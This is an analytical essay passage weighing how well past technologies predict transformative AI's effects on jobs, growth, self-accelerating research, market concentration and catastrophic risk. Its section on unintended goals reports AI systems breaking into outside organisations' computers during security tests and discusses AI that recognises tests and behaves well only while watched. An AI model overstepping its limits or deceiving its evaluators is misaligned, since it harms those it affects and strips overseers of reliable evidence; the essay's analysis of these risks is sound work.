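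Acemoglu and Restrepo found some support for this in American job titles. Total employment grew by 17.5 per cent between 1980 and 2007, and occupations with new job titles accounted for about half of that growth. A new title is only a rough sign of a new task, but they counted titles at the start of each decade, so the growth that followed cannot have created the titles.

*The Race Between Machine and Man*, a 2016 working paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, models the balance between automating tasks and inventing new ones for people. When machines take over many tasks, wages fall relative to the cost of machines, which makes it more profitable to invent work for people and so restores the balance. But if machines are cheap enough relative to wages, firms eventually automate every task. The balance could also shift permanently if inventing ways to automate tasks became easier than inventing new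 tasks.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which people keep an advantage at new tasks only temporarily, because their work produces the data that trains AI to do it. In the past, a new occupation could last for generations before anyone built a machine for it. If AI needed only a year or two of examples to learn a task, new tasks would still appear, but they would not support careers.

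Some economists reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still be useful at whatever they are least bad at. The essay on horses tests this with an invented farm. A horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse should plough, because each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. If hauling earns 5 cents per ton-mile, the horse adds 50 cents a day. If it costs 60 cents a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it. Comparative advantage determines which job suits the horse best, but it doesn't guarantee that the job will cover the cost of keeping the horse.

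Cheap AI could also lower the cost of living, so that people could manage on lower wages. Horses became cheaper to keep to some extent, since the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. They were still replaced, probably because stables, vets and the farmer's time did not get cheaper. For people, land and housing might be the costs that do not fall.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, note two other differences between people and horses. People can own capital, so they could live on the profits of machines, and many customers want to deal with another human being. The first difference helps only people who own capital, and economists expect wealth to become more concentrated if AI advances rapidly. On the second, *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that television and film now earn at least 20 times as much as theatre, so people's taste for live human performance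 did not protect most of that market. The paper leaves open how far such tastes will change.

The best recent evidence on jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of less exposed workers of the same age. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

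Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. That is plausible because hiring cutbacks hurt first-time job seekers most. But the gap kept widening long after the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024. A review by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain since 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it cannot explain any decline that began before then.

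AI probably accounts for part of the gap. That would fit both Leontief's prediction and Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which some workers lose tasks before new ones appear. The possibility that AI will replace most human work mainly weakens predictions about distribution. Electrification and steam are reassuring precedents only if people can still find new tasks faster than machines learn to do them.

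### Research that speeds itself up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A simple equation shows what else his argument needs:

dA/dt = c · A^k

*A* is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and *c* is a constant. Research effort does not appear separately because it grows with *A*, as it would if better AI did more of the research. The growth rate, c · A^(k−1), is constant if *k* is 1. As technology improves, it falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The table shows how long successive doublings take when *c* is 0.1 and *A* starts at 1.

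| *k* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years |

In the last row, *A* becomes infinite after 20 years. No real quantity can do that, so the equation would have to stop applying before then.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, split *k* into two parts. The first is the effect of past discoveries on the next ones, which is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors because good ideas become harder to find. The second is the extra research that better AI supplies, multiplied by how much that research achieves. If the first part is 0.4, the second has to exceed 0.6 for progress to accelerate without more people or computers. If the second were only 0.5, AI could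 do all the research and still not cause an explosion, a possibility Good did not allow for.

Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers use computers to design chips. Yet Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* reports that American growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user's productivity has not risen in proportion.

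Jones, a Stanford economist, explains this by "weak links", the steps that limit the whole process because machines cannot speed them up. Suppose a job has two steps, and a worker could do *a* of the first or *b* of the second in an hour. The number of finished jobs per hour is then

1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

If a job has two steps that each take a worker half an hour, the worker finishes one job an hour. Making the first step instant only raises this to two, because the second step still takes half an hour. Software releases may speed up less than coding for the same reason.

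Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, applied a more general version of this idea to the American economy. They estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. Most of that growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. In their main projection, AI continues this pattern and growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In an extreme version, the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite around 2060. This happens only once machines can do the last remaining tasks.

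These results are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a rival model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The disagreement is largely about how quickly AI will automate the last tasks.

According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the last task left to people will be checking the machines' work. Even if AI did 99 per cent of a job, the time people took to check it would limit how fast the job got done. That seems right as long as firms insist on human checks. A firm under pressure from competitors could skip them, which would remove the limit and increase the danger.

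Forecasts based on what AI can already do are much lower. The same paper reports Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) predicts a sustained gain comparable to that from electricity or computing, without an explosion. These estimates are sensitive to their assumptions. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. Estimates like Acemoglu's add up cost savings on existing tasks, so they leave out most of the gains that faster research might bring.

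AI companies report that AI is speeding up their research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. The figure is self-reported, and writing code is only one step in research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) warns against treating such assistance as evidence of sustained self-improvement, since a better component does not necessarily make a system better at research.

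Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, they calculated that each extra point must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to accelerate on its own. Engineers' reports suggest a figure of about 9 per cent since AI coding agents arrived, which implies that *k* is still below 1. The calculation is rough, and METR's experiment showed that developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing recently, so *k* could pass 1 soon.

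Limited computing power may keep *k* down. By one estimate, OpenAI spent a tenth of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. AI that generates ten times as many ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them. But higher revenue can pay for more chips, which adds a second feedback loop through the economy.

Faster AI research also might not speed up progress in everything else. AI could become extremely good at tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as making software run faster, and improve much less at tasks that are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "narrow" acceleration. Its effects on the economy would be uneven, and people might see rapid gains on tests but little change in their own work.

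This property mostly weakens predictions about size and speed. If *k* passed 1, the 2 per cent growth that electricity and computers sustained would be a poor guide to how large AI's effects could be, and the history of factory electrification would not predict how quickly AI itself improves.

### Goals that nobody chose

An electric motor does what its designer built it to do until it breaks. AI developers instead shape a system's behaviour by rewarding outputs they like, and training strengthens whatever produced those outputs. The system may learn something slightly different from what the developers wanted, and the difference may appear only in a new situation. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of an AI that is asked for a coffee and starts a coffee business nobody wanted in order to provide it.

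In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into outside organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Because the tests were meant to measure hacking ability, these incidents are stronger evidence that AI can overstep its makers' limits than that it has lasting goals of its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such behaviour will lead to catastrophe. They argue that a system that took orders too literally would fail in minor uses long before anyone trusted it with important ones, and they regard AI that deceives its testers as an engineering problem. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that the American armed forces already use AI widely, and that competing companies have a reason to release systems that still make errors. This competition is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which assumes that firms will wait for good results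 before handing over control.

Living things are the closest historical comparison to AI. For thousands of years, farmers have used fences, breeding and training to manage animals that have their own aims. Microbes also respond to human measures in ways nobody intended, as antibiotic resistance shows. Neither comparison is exact. A bacterium cannot behave differently because a scientist is watching, so a laboratory can learn whether a drug works by growing a sample with it. An AI system that could recognise a test might behave well during it and badly afterwards, so passing would be much weaker evidence of its later behaviour.

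The comparison with microbes is still somewhat reassuring. Doctors have not eliminated antibiotic resistance, but for 80 years they have limited its damage by monitoring infections and changing treatments. AI developers can also monitor and correct their systems.

There is also disagreement about what kind of risk AI's own goals pose. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Better measurements settled the matter, and they think research could similarly show that the risk from AI's own goals is zero. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares it to nuclear war, because the danger depends on billions of future choices that no measurement can reveal in advance. Both comparisons are partly right, since research can show whether a particular system hides its behaviour, but not what companies will build next or how carefully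 they will use it.

AI systems might have goals their developers did not intend, and such systems could mislead the people testing them. This possibility weakens predictions that AI will be as manageable as past technologies. Sanitation and electrification had serious dangers, but engineers could test for them without this problem.

### A few private suppliers

Training a leading AI model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. *AI and the Economy* adds that one model can serve millions of people at once and that use generates data for improving it, all of which favours large suppliers. If training costs $5 billion and serving each user costs $10 a year, a company with 500 million users must charge each of them $20 to cover its costs in a year, while one with 50 million users must charge $110.

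Concentrated ownership of a general purpose technology is not new. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three quarters of America's privately owned electricity business, and in 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the largest groups. Makrehchi thinks the political conflict over factories in the nineteenth century also came from concentrated ownership rather than from the factories themselves.

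Electricity companies were easier to control than AI companies in one respect. Each had wires in a particular territory, so a state could set its prices and inspect its accounts, whereas an AI company can serve customers in a hundred countries from data centres in one. But a business can switch AI suppliers far more easily than a factory could switch power companies. Makrehchi also expects open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to use, to remain a counterweight to the largest firms. If those models stay close to the best private ones, competition should pass much of the gain from AI on to customers.

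AI companies keep private much of the data needed to measure how AI feeds back into research. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI as a researcher, and little on how fast the companies' methods were improving. They published a list of figures that only the companies could supply. A utility commission in the 1920s could demand the equivalent figures from a power company.

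Concentration mainly weakens predictions about distribution, because AI companies, unlike Boston's waterworks, have no duty to supply everyone. Delivery over existing networks weakens predictions about how fast AI will spread. The effect on manageability is mixed, because governments can inspect five companies more easily than 5,000, but a fault in a model that hundreds of millions of people use could appear everywhere at once, whereas a contaminated reservoir sickens one city.

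### Harms that leave no second chance

Societies have usually made technologies safer after accidents, as Congress did with drugs after the sulfa syrup poisonings. This method fails if the first accident is a catastrophe. That is why people compare AI to nuclear weapons, which could kill hundreds of millions of people in a day.

Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, but only nine have them today. One reason is that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few plants can produce in quantity. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can also check how much of these materials a country holds, and treaties work better when what they restrict can be measured.

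Part of the nuclear approach could work for AI. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and governments could count the chips and buildings. But as Makrehchi points out, a finished model spreads easily once its developer publishes the weights, and controls that rely on slow treaties may not keep up with the copying. The nuclear comparison is therefore more useful for deciding who may train dangerous models than for controlling copies of them.

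The fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the probability of 81 years without one would be 0.99^81, or 44 per cent. The record rules out a very high annual risk, but not one that would make nuclear war likely within a few centuries.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* considers engineered disease the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI could contribute without any goals of its own, just by making a dangerous pathogen easier for people to design and produce. The history of penicillin suggests a partial reply: making a weapon takes equipment, materials and practical skill as well as a design. These requirements are an obstacle for an amateur but a much smaller one for a government laboratory.

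In an earlier version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, since damaging one link can be enough to cause serious harm. In the two-step job, a worker who does both steps at a speed of 2 finishes one job an hour. Making one step infinitely fast only doubles output, but an attacker who cuts one step's speed by 95 per cent, to 0.1, reduces output by about 90 per cent. An AI that was superhuman only at programming could not transform the economy by itself, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system.

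Nobody has yet used AI to do harm on the scale of a nuclear war, so there is no direct evidence about how likely that is. This possibility weakens predictions that AI will be manageable more than any other concern does. Drugs and electricity became safer mostly because people corrected mistakes, and that experience is little help with a mistake that people would not survive.

### How well each past technology predicts AI

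The ratings below are judgements about how useful each case is for predicting the effects of transformative AI. A case can get a good rating for a narrow question and still be a poor guide to AI in general.

| Past change | Size | Speed | Distribution | Manageability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitation | Poor: it mostly saved young children, and few now die in rich countries | Poor: cities had to build pipes, while AI uses existing networks | Fair: poor families gained most, but only because public authorities supplied everyone | Fair: compulsory rules stopped towns from harming their neighbours, under a single legislature |
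| Antibiotics | Fair for a single medical advance: sulfa drugs added less than a year to life expectancy | Good for AI-designed drugs: production and trials can take longer than discovery | Fair: people benefited only if they could reach a doctor | Fair: drug approval is a useful model, but a drug cannot recognise a test |
| Electrification | Poor: motors took over physical tasks and did not speed up research as AI might | Good for how firms reorganise, poor for how AI reaches users or improves | Fair: it created more jobs than it destroyed, but people could still find new tasks | Poor: its accidents were local and easy to understand |
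| Industrial Revolution | Fair: it proves that so large a change can happen, but no single technology caused it | Poor: it took generations, and AI may not need new machines in every workplace | Good as a warning: British wages lagged behind output for decades | Poor for catastrophes: reforms followed decades of harm that societies could survive |
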